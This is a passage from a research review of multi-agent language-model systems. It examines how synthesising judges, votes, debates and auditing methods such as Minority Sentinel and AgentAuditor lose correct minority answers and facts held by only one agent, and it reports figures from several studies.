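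The same selection probably explains some of the increase in the other two failures. Within MedAgents alone, the rate of authority bias rose from 42.4% to 69.6% and then 72.1%, so a change in the mix of systems is not the main cause of that increase. But these were still MedAgents' harder cases.

There is better evidence that judges can be inconsistent between rounds. In one case about a published study, the judge treated the same blood-related finding as sufficient for "yes" in the first round and as support for "maybe" in the second. The auditor flagged this kind of reversal in 101 of the 545 cases with more than one round.

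### How many flags are correct?

The researchers checked the auditor on 200 flagged and 200 unflagged steps, 20 of each for every type of failure. Three clinicians judged each step, and their majority view served as the reference. The clinicians rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found 6 failures that the auditor had missed.

The study reports a specificity of 76.9% for minority suppression, which is the share of steps without suppression that the auditor correctly left unflagged. The figure is low because the researchers made flagged steps half of the sample. It can't apply to the full set of cases, because the auditor would then have wrongly flagged about 23% of steps without suppression, and it flagged only 4.67% of all steps.

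A better estimate uses the share of flags that clinicians confirmed and the share of unflagged steps in which they found a failure. Let *f* be the proportion of steps that the auditor flagged, *c* the proportion of flags that were correct, and *m* the proportion of unflagged steps with a missed failure. The estimated true rate is

*fc* + (1 − *f*)*m*.

| Failure | Steps flagged | Flags confirmed | Failures among unflagged steps | Estimated true rate |
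|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority suppression | 4.67% | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3.3% |
| Authority bias | 26.97% | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 17.5% |
| Contradiction neglect | 4.71% | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 8.8% |

These rates are per step, and a case can contain several steps. The same correction lowers the 5.11% rate for cases to about 3.6%, which is slightly too low because a case with two flags has two chances of containing a real failure.

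The correction lowers the estimates for minority suppression and authority bias but nearly doubles the estimate for contradiction neglect. A single missed failure accounts for more than half of the corrected contradiction neglect estimate. The samples are too small for precise corrections. Even when none of 20 sampled unflagged steps contains a missed failure, the miss rate could be as high as about 14%. The miss rate for suppression is probably much lower, since many unflagged steps had no correct minority to suppress.

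The clinicians also disagreed with one another most often about these three failures. Their agreement scores were between 0.41 and 0.50, compared with an average of 0.63 across all ten failures, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Even experts find it difficult to decide whether a judge ignored a contradiction or reasonably treated it as minor.

The audit also gives a rough idea of how much suppression contributes to wrong answers. ColaCare, MAC, HealthcareAgent and MedAgents answered 2,585 of 9,580 cases wrongly, and the auditor flagged suppression in 481 of the 9,580. Even if every flag was correct and every flagged case ended with a wrong answer, suppression would be present in only 19% of the errors. Unless the auditor missed many instances, most errors had another source, such as all the agents being wrong from the start.

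### How often do judges overrule wrong minorities?

The suppression rate doesn't count the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct majority, so a judge that always sided with the minority would have a rate of zero. MedAgentAudit doesn't report how often the systems rightly overruled a wrong minority, so its rates can't show whether a judge deferred too much to majorities.

*Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined debates on six benchmarks and found that the agents split two to one on 39.1% of questions. The minority was correct in 25.5% of these splits, or 10.0% of all questions. Voting missed an available correct answer on a similar share of problems in Lee and colleagues' mathematics study.

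*Minority Sentinel* also tested using a language-model judge to decide when to overturn the majority. The judge lowered overall accuracy by 1.37 percentage points. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), which discusses the result, reports that the judge read the full debate log and that only 42.7% of its reversals were correct.

If the judge replaced a wrong majority answer with a correct one on *x*% of questions, and a correct majority answer with a wrong one on *y*%, then these two figures mean that *x* − *y* = −1.37 and *x*/(*x* + *y*) = 0.427. Solving gives *x* ≈ 4.0 and *y* ≈ 5.4.

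The judge therefore chose the correct minority's answer on about 4% of questions and overruled it on about 6%, so it overruled about 60% of correct minorities. Wrong minorities were much more common, at about 29% of all questions. The judge chose a wrong minority's answer over a correct majority's on 5.4% of all questions, or about 19% of those with a wrong minority. These estimates assume that the published figures cover the same set of questions.

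The judge was more likely to accept a minority answer when it was right, so it had some ability to tell the difference. Accuracy still fell because there were about three times as many wrong minorities as correct ones. A suppression rate of 60% sounds poor, but a judge that reduced it by accepting more minority answers of both kinds could do even more damage. (A later section covers rules for deciding when to overturn a majority.)

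### Answers lost before the final step

A correct answer can also be lost before the judge decides. In one of the medical cases, an agent first chose the correct answer to a pathology question but mistook a specimen label in the image for a surgical clamp. The later discussion built on this mistake, and the agents eventually all agreed on the wrong answer.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) studied debates on logical reasoning tasks and found that majority pressure suppressed agents' independent corrections. Agents that started in a correct majority ended the debate correct more than 97% of the time. Agents in a correct minority were more likely to keep their answers than agents in a wrong minority were to correct theirs. Wrong minorities can also persist, so a minority's persistence is only weak evidence that it is right.

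In the experiments in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, one round of debate eliminated disagreement. The researchers also tested a verifier that could replace answers before the final vote. It had a small effect on the outcome when used before the debate and none afterwards. This kind of correction can only work while some agents still disagree, because changing one vote can't alter the result when the rest of the panel agrees.

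*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) proposes measuring this kind of loss by the wrong-unanimity rate, the share of questions on which all three agents end with the same wrong answer. It reports the rate separately for questions the initial majority got right and those it got wrong. The study also compares debate with the same number of rounds of reflection, to separate the effect of communication from that of having more time to revise. Across the three models tested, agents that communicated repeatedly tended to end up right or wrong together.

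An audit of the final step should therefore include the answers the agents gave before they saw one another's replies. Comparing the merged answer only with the last round will show no suppression in the pathology case, because no agent still held the correct answer by then.

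## What happens to facts and ideas that only one agent contributes?

An agent can agree with the majority and still contribute a fact that no other agent mentions. If the judge leaves that fact out of the merged answer, an audit that compares only the agents' answers will miss the omission, even if the fact would have changed every answer.

Stasser and Titus (1985) described this kind of loss in human groups. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, they argued that groups often fail to pool what their members know. Discussion tends to focus on information that all the members already had and information that supports their existing preferences. In their experiment, which simulated a political caucus, each member read partial descriptions of the candidates that made the best one look weaker than the full information would have.

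### Hidden profiles

Psychologists call a situation a hidden profile when group members can identify the best choice only by pooling facts they hold privately. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives an example with three members and two candidates, A and B. Points a1 to a4 favour A, and points b1 to b3 favour B.

| Member | Points that all three members know | Point that only this member knows |
|---|---|---|
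| X | a1, b1, b2, b3 | a2 |
| Y | a1, b1, b2, b3 | a3 |
| Z | a1, b1, b2, b3 | a4 |

Each member knows two points for A and three for B, so all three initially prefer B. Together they know four points for A and three for B. If every point has the same weight, A is the better candidate, and a vote before the discussion would unanimously choose the wrong one. The textbook reports that groups chose the better candidate 83% of the time when every member had all the information, which suggests that the difficulty is pooling the facts rather than understanding them.

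Each shared fact would be more likely to come up than a private one even if nobody preferred shared facts. Suppose each member independently mentions each point it knows with probability *p*. A private point comes up with probability *p*, but a point that all three members know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. If *p* is one half, that is 50% for a private point and 87.5% for a shared one. On average, 2.6 points for B and 2.4 for A would then come up, so B would still look better. A would have more points on average only if each member mentioned more than about 63% of what it knows.

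Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Every member received the same half of the information, and the researchers divided the other half among them. The groups focused on the shared half, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much private information they discussed.

A system with a synthesising judge can lose a private fact in two places. In the release example, Agent D might read three recommendations to release and drop the failed payment test from its next reply. The judge would then never receive the fact, and a better judge wouldn't help. Or D might report the failed test and the judge might leave it out of the merged answer.

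### Facts lost during discussion

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a four-step method called DELIBTRACE to measure how many facts disappear while agents discuss a question.

1. GPT-5 splits a background text into short, self-contained facts and merges those that overlap. It then marks a fact as critical if it could influence the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text.
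2. GPT-5 groups the facts into four partial perspectives, which may overlap. Each agent receives one perspective and an assigned answer, yes or no, and writes a post that mentions all its facts.
3. Over three rounds, the agents read one another's posts and rewrite their own view as a single paragraph.
4. After each round, GPT-5 checks which facts each agent's text still expresses. A fact that the text only partly supports doesn't count.

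The researchers applied this to 710 ethical disputes from Reddit, in which readers disagreed about whether the author was in the wrong, and to 1,044 news articles on contested subjects. Each case had about eight critical facts on average.

Let *F* be the set of facts that the agents received and *F*ⱼ the set that at least one agent's text expresses after round *j*. Retention for the whole system is

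|*F* ∩ *F*ⱼ| / |*F* ∪ *F*ⱼ|.

Because the check covers only facts in *F*, this is the share of those facts that still appear somewhere. The table shows the result for critical facts after three rounds. In the "all" columns, every agent read every other agent's text, and in the "chain" columns, each agent read only its neighbours'.

| Model | Ethics, all | Ethics, chain | News, all | News, chain |
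|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.9% |

The agents' opening posts contained nearly all the critical facts. On the news articles, groups of GPT-4.1 agents then lost between 68% and 73% of those facts, while groups of Qwen agents lost about 30%. The choice of model had a much larger effect than which agents could read each other's posts.

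Wan and colleagues also apply the formula to each agent's own facts and average the results. These scores are lower, but they are harder to interpret because an agent's score falls when it picks up a new fact. In one ethical dispute, a woman plans to let her boyfriend miss their holiday because he hasn't renewed his passport. One agent began with six facts about the case. After the second round it expressed two of them, plus one it had picked up from the others, so it scored two out of seven, or 28.6%. Without the new fact it would have scored two out of six, or 33.3%. Even so, the agent had dropped four of its six original facts, and its paragraph discussed reminders and the trip but no longer mentioned the passport.

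A fact counts as lost if no agent repeats it in the current round, even if an earlier post contains it. The agents can no longer see such a fact, because the prompt for each new round contains the agent's previous text and the other agents' texts but not the original facts. The prompt does tell the agents to keep the facts they know as far as possible. A judge would still receive a lost fact from the opening posts if it read the complete discussion instead of only the last round. Giving the agents their original facts in every round might prevent much of the loss, but the study didn't test this.

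Agents lost far more facts when they read one another's texts. GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts when they revised their news posts three times without seeing any others, and 67.8% in a full discussion. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to agents responding to, summarising and aligning with one another. But an agent that has to address several other opinions in one paragraph also has less room for its own facts, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from conformity.

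How much a model usually writes may also matter. When asked to describe 100 other news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146. GPT-4.1's brevity is consistent with its heavy losses, but Gemini wrote the most and still lost more facts than Qwen.

The results don't show whether private facts disappear faster than shared ones. In the news cases, the four perspectives contained an average of 3.8 critical facts each, or about 15 in total. A case had an average of 8.2 different critical facts, so each one appeared in nearly two perspectives on average. The study also relied on GPT-5 to label which facts were critical, and human annotators agreed with those labels about 77% of the time.

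### Do the lost facts matter?

The facts that survived were more general than those that disappeared. GPT-5 rated each fact's abstractness from 1 to 5, and surviving facts averaged 2.73, compared with 2.33 for lost ones. GPT-5 also judged that, after three rounds, the surviving facts would seriously mislead a reader about the original case in 64.5% of the ethics cases and 58.4% of the news cases. The surviving facts were more likely to be misleading when there were fewer of them, but the correlations were modest (−0.26 and −0.31), so it also matters which facts are missing.

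Wan and colleagues then took ethical cases with a clear answer that a single model had judged correctly from the full text. After a discussion, the majority of agents was wrong in 19.2% of them. Lost facts probably contributed, but other features of the set-up could have too. The agents began with partial information and assigned answers, and because the single model had judged every selected case correctly, discussion could not improve on its results.

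Two possible remedies had limited effects. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts, so a discussion can keep opposing positions and still lose the evidence for them. A group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen retained 59.8% of critical news facts, compared with 35.7% for a group of three GPT models. Wan and colleagues conclude that diversity slows the loss, but single-model groups retained an average of 56.2% across the three models, so most of the advantage may come from including Gemini and Qwen, which lose fewer facts.

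A false claim from one agent can also spread. In another test, GPT-5 wrote a plausible falsehood about each news article, and one agent received it as its evidence. When all the agents could read one another, the falsehood appeared in 58.9% of the system's final outputs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the retention of true facts, because the check for the falsehood also counted outputs that implied it or stated part of it. It does show that a system can drop well-founded facts while passing on an unfounded one, so keeping every claim that only one agent holds would be a poor remedy for lost facts.

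### Agreement before the facts are pooled

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, offers a mathematical account of how agents can agree too early. It adapts a model that physicists use for magnets. Each agent chooses between two options and sees what the others chose. Let *m* be the average choice, from −1 if everyone picks one option to +1 if everyone picks the other. In the simplest version, for a large group of identical agents,

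*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[(*Jm*(*t*) + *h*) / *T*],

where *J* is the strength of conformity, *h* is each agent's initial leaning and *T* is the randomness of its choices. If *J*/*T* is greater than 1, even a tiny leaning produces a large majority.

For example, suppose *h*/*T* is 0.02, so an agent alone picks the favoured option 51% of the time. The group settles at about 55% in favour when *J*/*T* is 0.8, and at about 93% when it is 1.5. The threshold is less sharp in the small groups that developers usually use. Okawa found a similar pattern when ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano chose investments and when six copies of an older GPT model compared pairs of answers. At low sampling temperatures, which make a model's output less random, a biased consensus formed within one or two rounds.

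The agents in the model respond to one another's choices, not the reasons behind them, so they can agree without exchanging any facts. In a hidden profile, every agent initially leans towards the wrong option, so strong conformity could lead them to agree on it before anyone mentions the private facts that favour the right one. The model doesn't track individual facts, so it can explain early agreement but not which facts are lost.

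### Ideas lost in the merge

When the agents never read one another's replies, any loss must happen in the judging and merging. Krishnan (2026) tested this in *LLM councils show groupthink* with 16 open-ended prompts, half strategy problems and half writing tasks. The experiment is small, and Krishnan published it in his own newsletter, Strange Loop Canon.

Krishnan combined several models' answers in three ways. In the first, another model read the answers and wrote a final version. The second followed Karpathy's llm-council, with peer review and a chairman. In the third, a model picked the best answer. Claude Sonnet cut the original answers into "cards", each holding one idea, observation or other important detail, and Krishnan grouped cards that appeared to mean the same thing. Two judges then rated the ideas without knowing which model had produced them or whether a council had kept them.

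| Way of combining | Good ideas from one model that survived | Good ideas from several models that survived |
|---|---|---|
| A further model writes the answer | 22% | Not given |
| Peer review, then a chairman writes | 24% | About a third |
| Pick one whole answer | 37% | 24% |

Both written versions lost about three quarters of the good ideas that only one model contributed. One lost idea, from a plan for recovering damaged customer data, was to ask users to confirm suspect details, such as a delivery address, the next time they logged in. Krishnan found that the merged answers usually read better than the originals, so a user would have had no obvious reason to suspect anything was missing.

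Krishnan's description implies that there were three original answers. If they contained similar numbers of good private ideas, a random pick would keep about a third of them, so the 37% for picking one answer isn't evidence that the picker recognised good ideas. It is more striking that the merged answers did worse than a random pick would, although the writer could draw on all three answers.

Peer review seemed to favour ideas that several models shared, but this finding is less secure. Krishnan acknowledges that there were few shared ideas, and the picker's figure for them is hard to explain. An idea that appears in at least two of three answers should be in a randomly picked answer at least two thirds of the time, yet the picker kept only 24% of these ideas. He attributes this to the picker discarding the other answers, but that can't account for such a low rate. The sample may have been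 too small, or the method may have missed many ideas when it compared the answers.

A judge can also have a good reason to drop a good idea. Two sensible strategies may be incompatible, and a story can't use every striking image. Krishnan's results therefore measure how many ideas disappeared, not how many the judge should have kept. They still fit Maryanskyy and colleagues' explanation of why selecting a reply beat writing a new one.

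### The same discussion with a different judge

Saving a discussion and changing only the model that reads it is a more controlled way to find where information disappears. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did this in *TeamGym*, using problems from law, finance, medicine and software engineering. For most problems, they identified a minimal set of facts, which is enough for a correct decision only if none is missing. They then controlled which agent held each fact.

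Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread across a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in source documents such as contracts and financial filings. In these tests, a coordinator questioned one agent at a time and then made the final decision, so the 22.9-point drop includes cases where facts never reached the coordinator and cases where it received them but failed to use them.

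The coordinator's questions caused some of the loss. On 59 finance problems, Park and colleagues compared using a coordinator with a discussion in which agents took turns addressing the whole problem. Taking turns was better by 17.8 points when each agent held one fact, and by 31.4 points when one agent held all but one of the facts. The coordinator nearly always called on the agents it needed, but it asked narrow questions, and the well-informed agent reported only some of its facts. In a rerun with the original questions, the difference between the two ways of distributing the facts was 15.5 points. It fell to 5.9 when the researchers listed the topics of the agent's facts and told the agent to report on each. The framing of a question can therefore keep a fact that only one agent holds from reaching the judge.

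Other tests kept the discussions fixed and changed which model made the decision. When Qwen models both discussed the problem and made the decision, taking turns worked better than having all agents reply at once. When GPT-5.5 made the decision from the same saved discussions, simultaneous replies worked best. Park and colleagues then inserted correct conclusions that combined only facts already in the discussion. In discussions by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the success rate by 14.6 points when Qwen decided and by 5.7 when GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 probably gained less because it was already better at combining the facts itself.

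A judge can also fail because other material surrounds the necessary facts. In 44 tax-law problems, some agents had the necessary facts, while others had none of them but did have source documents to discuss. The team succeeded 21.2% of the time. When the researchers deleted the messages from the agents without the facts, left the messages containing the facts unchanged, and had the model decide again, it succeeded 68.9% of the time. The test doesn't show whether the extra messages did harm because they were long, distracting or contradictory.

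Some failures occur before the final step. In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to work in a team, then had both the trained and untrained versions make final decisions from each version's discussions. The trained model's discussions raised the average score from about 50 to about 57, whichever version decided. Changing only the version that made the decision had no significant effect. This was a single training run, but it shows how an auditor could use saved discussions to find out whether the agents or the judge need improvement.

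TeamGym scores the final decision, and most of its decisions are choices, short answers or calculations. A judge could use a private fact correctly and never mention it, so these results don't measure what share of private facts would remain in a merged text.

### Rare opinions in public consultations

Unusual contributions are much harder to preserve in summaries of public opinion, because one text may have to cover a thousand people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measured the small shortfall for minority opinions in this setting. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions. A small model trained on human ratings scored, from 0 to 1, how well a summary captured each opinion.

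The researchers defined a minority opinion in two ways. First, they surveyed 1,000 people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives, and asked whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes received lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Second, they used a program to find opinions whose content was unusual among those with the same stance or topic. These scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI.

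The two definitions mostly picked out different people. One person who felt in the minority wrote that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, as many others had. The program picked out someone who didn't feel unusual but made a rare argument, that tariffs were valuable for restarting conversations about race. The rare argument is closer to a private fact in a hidden profile, because no other contribution would supply it if a summary left it out.

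These gaps are averages on a scale that doesn't translate directly into omitted opinions. The scoring model's ratings also correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48. The model may give unusual opinions lower scores even when a summary covers them, and comparing randomly chosen groups wouldn't reveal that.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent advantage for opinions near the start or end of the input list, in an analysis covering two summarising models, two questions and lists of 500 or 1,000 opinions. However, an abstract on Stanford's website and the full paper's list of contributions both name input order as a source of bias. The finding doesn't contradict the order effects in pairwise judging, since choosing between two answers is a different task, and one opinion among a thousand has little influence wherever it appears.

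### Is it bias or only brevity?

A merged answer that is much shorter than its inputs has to leave something out. Length limits can remove necessary facts even before the merge. In one of Park and colleagues' tests on legal problems, increasing the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Increasing it to 256 brought no further gain.

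The need for brevity explains why a merged answer drops some claims, but not which ones it drops. Suppose four replies contain 24 different claims, of which 6 are shared (made by several agents) and 18 are private (made by only one), and the merged answer has room for 12. A judge that chose at random would keep, on average, 3 shared claims and 9 private ones. A judge that gave priority to shared claims would keep all 6 of them and only 6 private ones. Both judges keep 50% of the claims overall, so an auditor would detect the second judge's preference for shared claims only by calculating the rate separately for each group.

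Even then, a difference between the groups may be justified. Several agents may mention the same fact because it is important, and independent reports make a fact more credible. A fair comparison would therefore take equally important facts from one verified record and randomly assign each to one agent or several, so that repetition is not evidence of a fact's importance or truth.

None of the experiments above makes this comparison for a written answer. Researchers could put the failed payment test in one reply in some runs and in three in others, keeping the replies the same length. The judge would merge each set many times under several word limits, and the researchers would record how often the merged answer mentioned the test. If the judge dropped the test more often when only one reply included it, even with room for every fact, lack of space couldn't be the reason. If the difference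 appeared only under tight limits, the lack of space would have forced the judge to leave something out, but the judge would still have favoured facts that more replies repeated.

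## When should a minority position prevail or be reported as dissent?

If only one agent finds a fact, the merged answer can include it with the facts the others found. Conflicting conclusions are harder to combine. In the release example, the company can't both release the software on Friday and hold it back, so the judge has to choose, and following the larger group is often sound.

### The case for the majority

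Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently. Each is right 70% of the time, and yes and no were equally likely before anyone answered. Four agents answer yes and one answers no. These answers have a probability of 0.7⁴ × 0.3 if yes is correct and 0.3⁴ × 0.7 if no is correct, so the odds that the majority is right are

(0.7⁴ × 0.3) / (0.3⁴ × 0.7) = (0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1,

or about 93%. The single no cancels one yes, and each of the three remaining votes multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3. In a 3 to 2 split, only one vote remains after cancelling, so the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent alone.

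If the four agreeing agents are copies that always give the same answer, their votes contain no more information than one vote. The split is then effectively 1 to 1, and the majority is right 50% of the time.

Real panels fall between these extremes. Different models learn from much of the same text, so they share some misconceptions but not all. Suppose the four agents give one shared answer on 10% of questions and answer independently on the rest. When they outvote the fifth agent 4 to 1, they are right about 77% of the time. If they share an answer on half of all questions, that figure falls to 57%. Even a little sharing has a large effect because all four disagree with the fifth on 42% of the questions with a shared answer, but on only 8% of the others.

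### How many independent votes does a panel have?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random errors. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A panel of the best available models may therefore be less independent than it looks.

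Some of this overlap may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option, which could mislead models that had no training in common. The effect on a vote is the same, because the models still choose the same wrong answer.

Researchers summarise the overlap as an effective number of votes. For *n* judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), it is

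*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

*SynthAVE* (2026) applies this formula to 21 configurations of model judges that checked e-commerce data. The average correlation between judges (ρ) was 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.8. The correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families, so mixing families reduced the correlation but left most of it.

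Other panels had similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

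A panel can still be useful under these conditions. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* did better together than any did alone. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also defends using agreement between independently trained models to check answers, but it treats uncorrelated errors as the decisive condition. The effective number describes how much a panel's average fluctuates, so it can't simply replace the vote count in the odds calculation above.

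### Does debate improve on voting?

If agents discuss a question first, the majority might deserve more trust because it has heard the objections. To test how much discussion adds, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several forms of debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. The centralised form, in which one agent merged the others' replies in every round, is the closest to a synthesising judge. The table shows average accuracy, using the best number of rounds for each form.

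| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Centralised debate | 66.7% | 60.9% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting alone improved on a single agent by 4.9 and 10.4 points, while the best debates improved on it by 1.7 and 7.9, so on average debate added nothing to the gain from voting. Centralised debate did worse than a single agent.

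For Qwen, voting's advantage comes from a single benchmark, arithmetic, where voting reached 99% and the best overall form of debate reached 76%. Without arithmetic, voting averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. Du and colleagues, using a different model, found that debate beat voting on arithmetic. For Llama, voting stays ahead by about two points even without arithmetic. Debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions when the agents had different professional roles (84.2% versus 82.4%).

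Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself. Suppose five identical agents start with a weight of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are correct, so the weights become 6 and 4 and each agent's chance of being right stays at 60%.

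Individual debates may move towards or away from the correct answer, but the expected belief in that answer stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. This result requires each agent to observe agents whose beliefs, on average, match its own.

The model's agents only count answers and never assess arguments, so the model isn't evidence that good arguments have no effect. But the real agents' average accuracy also barely changed from round to round. When Choi and colleagues made agents keep any answer that matched the majority's, the accuracy of two-round Qwen debates rose by about three points, so for these small language models the majority was a better guide than the discussion.

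### Learning when to overturn a vote

A good default can still have exceptions if something other than the vote count shows when the minority is right. *Minority Sentinel* looks for such signs in how the agents behave during a debate.

1. Three agents (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answer separately. Over two further rounds they read one another's replies, revise their own, and state whether they changed their position and why.
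2. If the final answers split two to one, a program converts the debate into 22 features. Ten describe behaviour, such as whether the minority kept its position and introduced new arguments, and four describe the votes. GPT-4o supplies the other eight by assessing the reasoning without seeing the correct answer.
3. A classifier made of decision trees, trained on other splits with known answers, estimates the probability that the minority is right.
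4. The system adopts the minority's answer if this probability is above a threshold, and otherwise keeps the majority's.

In the study, the agents split on 686 of 1,754 questions. The minority was right in 175 of those splits, and the study counts the majority as right in the other 511.

| Rule for splits | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities overturned | Change in accuracy, in points |
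|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt the minority answer | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Difference in reasoning scores only | 7 | 3 | +0.23 |
| Classifier with all 22 features | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

The classifier raised accuracy from 74.3% to about 76.0% by intervening rarely. It corrected 22% of the wrong majorities and overturned 1.8% of the right ones.

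Whether a rule helps depends on how its corrections compare with its mistakes. Let *m* be the share of splits in which the minority is right, *r* the share of wrong majorities that the rule corrects, and *o* the share of right majorities that it overturns. The rule raises accuracy if

*mr* > (1 − *m*)*o*.

Here *m* is 25.5%, so *r* must be at least 2.9 times *o*. GPT-4o overturned 18% of the right majorities. To break even, it needed to correct about 54% of the wrong ones, but it corrected only 40%.

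The reported gain is probably too high, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each of the six benchmarks using the same predictions on which they then measured the gain. A threshold that never overturns the majority gives a gain of zero, so searching for the best threshold will rarely produce a loss. This makes the accuracy gains on all six benchmarks weaker evidence than they seem. With one threshold for all the data, the largest gain was 1.08 points, and only thresholds between 0.61 and 0.95 produced any gain. If the estimated probabilities were accurate, the best threshold would be 0.5, so the classifier seems to have overestimated the minorities' chances of being right.

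The evidence is better for school mathematics, where all 11 reversals were correct. Mathematics debates give clear signs, such as one agent finding another's calculation error. On a pronoun test, the system made only one reversal.

Some wrong minorities behaved just like right ones. In six of the nine wrong reversals, the dissenter was GPT-4o-mini, which the developers had told to act as a rigorous auditor and resist conformity. An agent following such instructions can look like one that keeps its position because of the evidence.

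The classifier takes little compute to run, but every split requires an extra assessment by GPT-4o. Without the eight features from that assessment, the gain was 1.43 points, so a developer could omit them at a modest loss. The training data is a bigger obstacle, because a developer needs hundreds of past disagreements with known answers, which a company deciding on a single release won't have.

### Comparing evidence where the reasoning diverges

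AgentAuditor, the system in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, examines the arguments themselves by directing the judge to the points where they diverge, so the judge has less to read than the full replies.

1. The system divides each agent's reasoning into small steps.
2. It combines the replies into a tree. If a step is close enough in meaning to one already in the tree, the reply follows the same path, and otherwise it starts a new branch. Several agents with the same argument therefore share one branch.
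3. At each fork, a model called the auditor receives the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It chooses a branch by checking facts, logic and the conditions in the question.
4. If the auditor is confident, the system discards the other branches. If not, it keeps several and compares their complete reasoning at the end.

In one school mathematics problem, the majority added cheese and pepperoni slices together, although the two pizzas had slices of different sizes. The auditor could reject that branch of reasoning at the mistaken step, no matter how many agents had repeated the mistake.

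The prompt also tells the auditor which agents support each branch, as a hint, and this could bias it towards the majority. To counter this, the researchers trained the auditor on cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. Accuracy was 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than with a standard version of the same method.

The researchers added AgentAuditor to five multi-agent systems and tested them on mathematics and general knowledge. Average accuracy was 2.7 to 3.6 points higher than with majority voting, and 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than with a judge that read the full replies. The improvement was smaller with stronger agents. On school mathematics, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gained only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

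| Method | School maths, majority right | School maths, minority right | Competition maths, majority right | Competition maths, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads full replies | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

The table shows how often each method chose the correct answer. AgentAuditor overturned 2.7% of right majorities in school mathematics and 8.3% in competition problems. The judge's 6.7% may be a misprint, because according to the paper's text AgentAuditor leads the judge by roughly nine points on both sets, which 56.7% would fit. The competition figures for right majorities are all exact twelfths, which suggests a small sample.

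AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge and none for a vote. In the method's description, a language model first divides the replies into steps. The 973 tokens probably don't include that work, since the judge used about 1,700 tokens to read all the replies. Training the auditor also takes compute.

Putting identical arguments on one branch protects against copied errors, but it discards useful evidence when the agents are independent. In the 4 to 1 split among independent agents, the auditor would have to choose correctly more than 93% of the time to do better than a vote. If the four agents were copies, the auditor would only have to be right more than half the time.

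### When every agent agrees

Both methods work only if at least one agent has the right answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each question on several medical tests. On three of the tests, all eight answers matched on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13.4% to 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder test, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Telling a model to act as devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous decisions. Supplying documents with evidence against the answer changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong decisions and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. A developer who wants useful dissent therefore has to supply new evidence.

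### Designs that publish dissent

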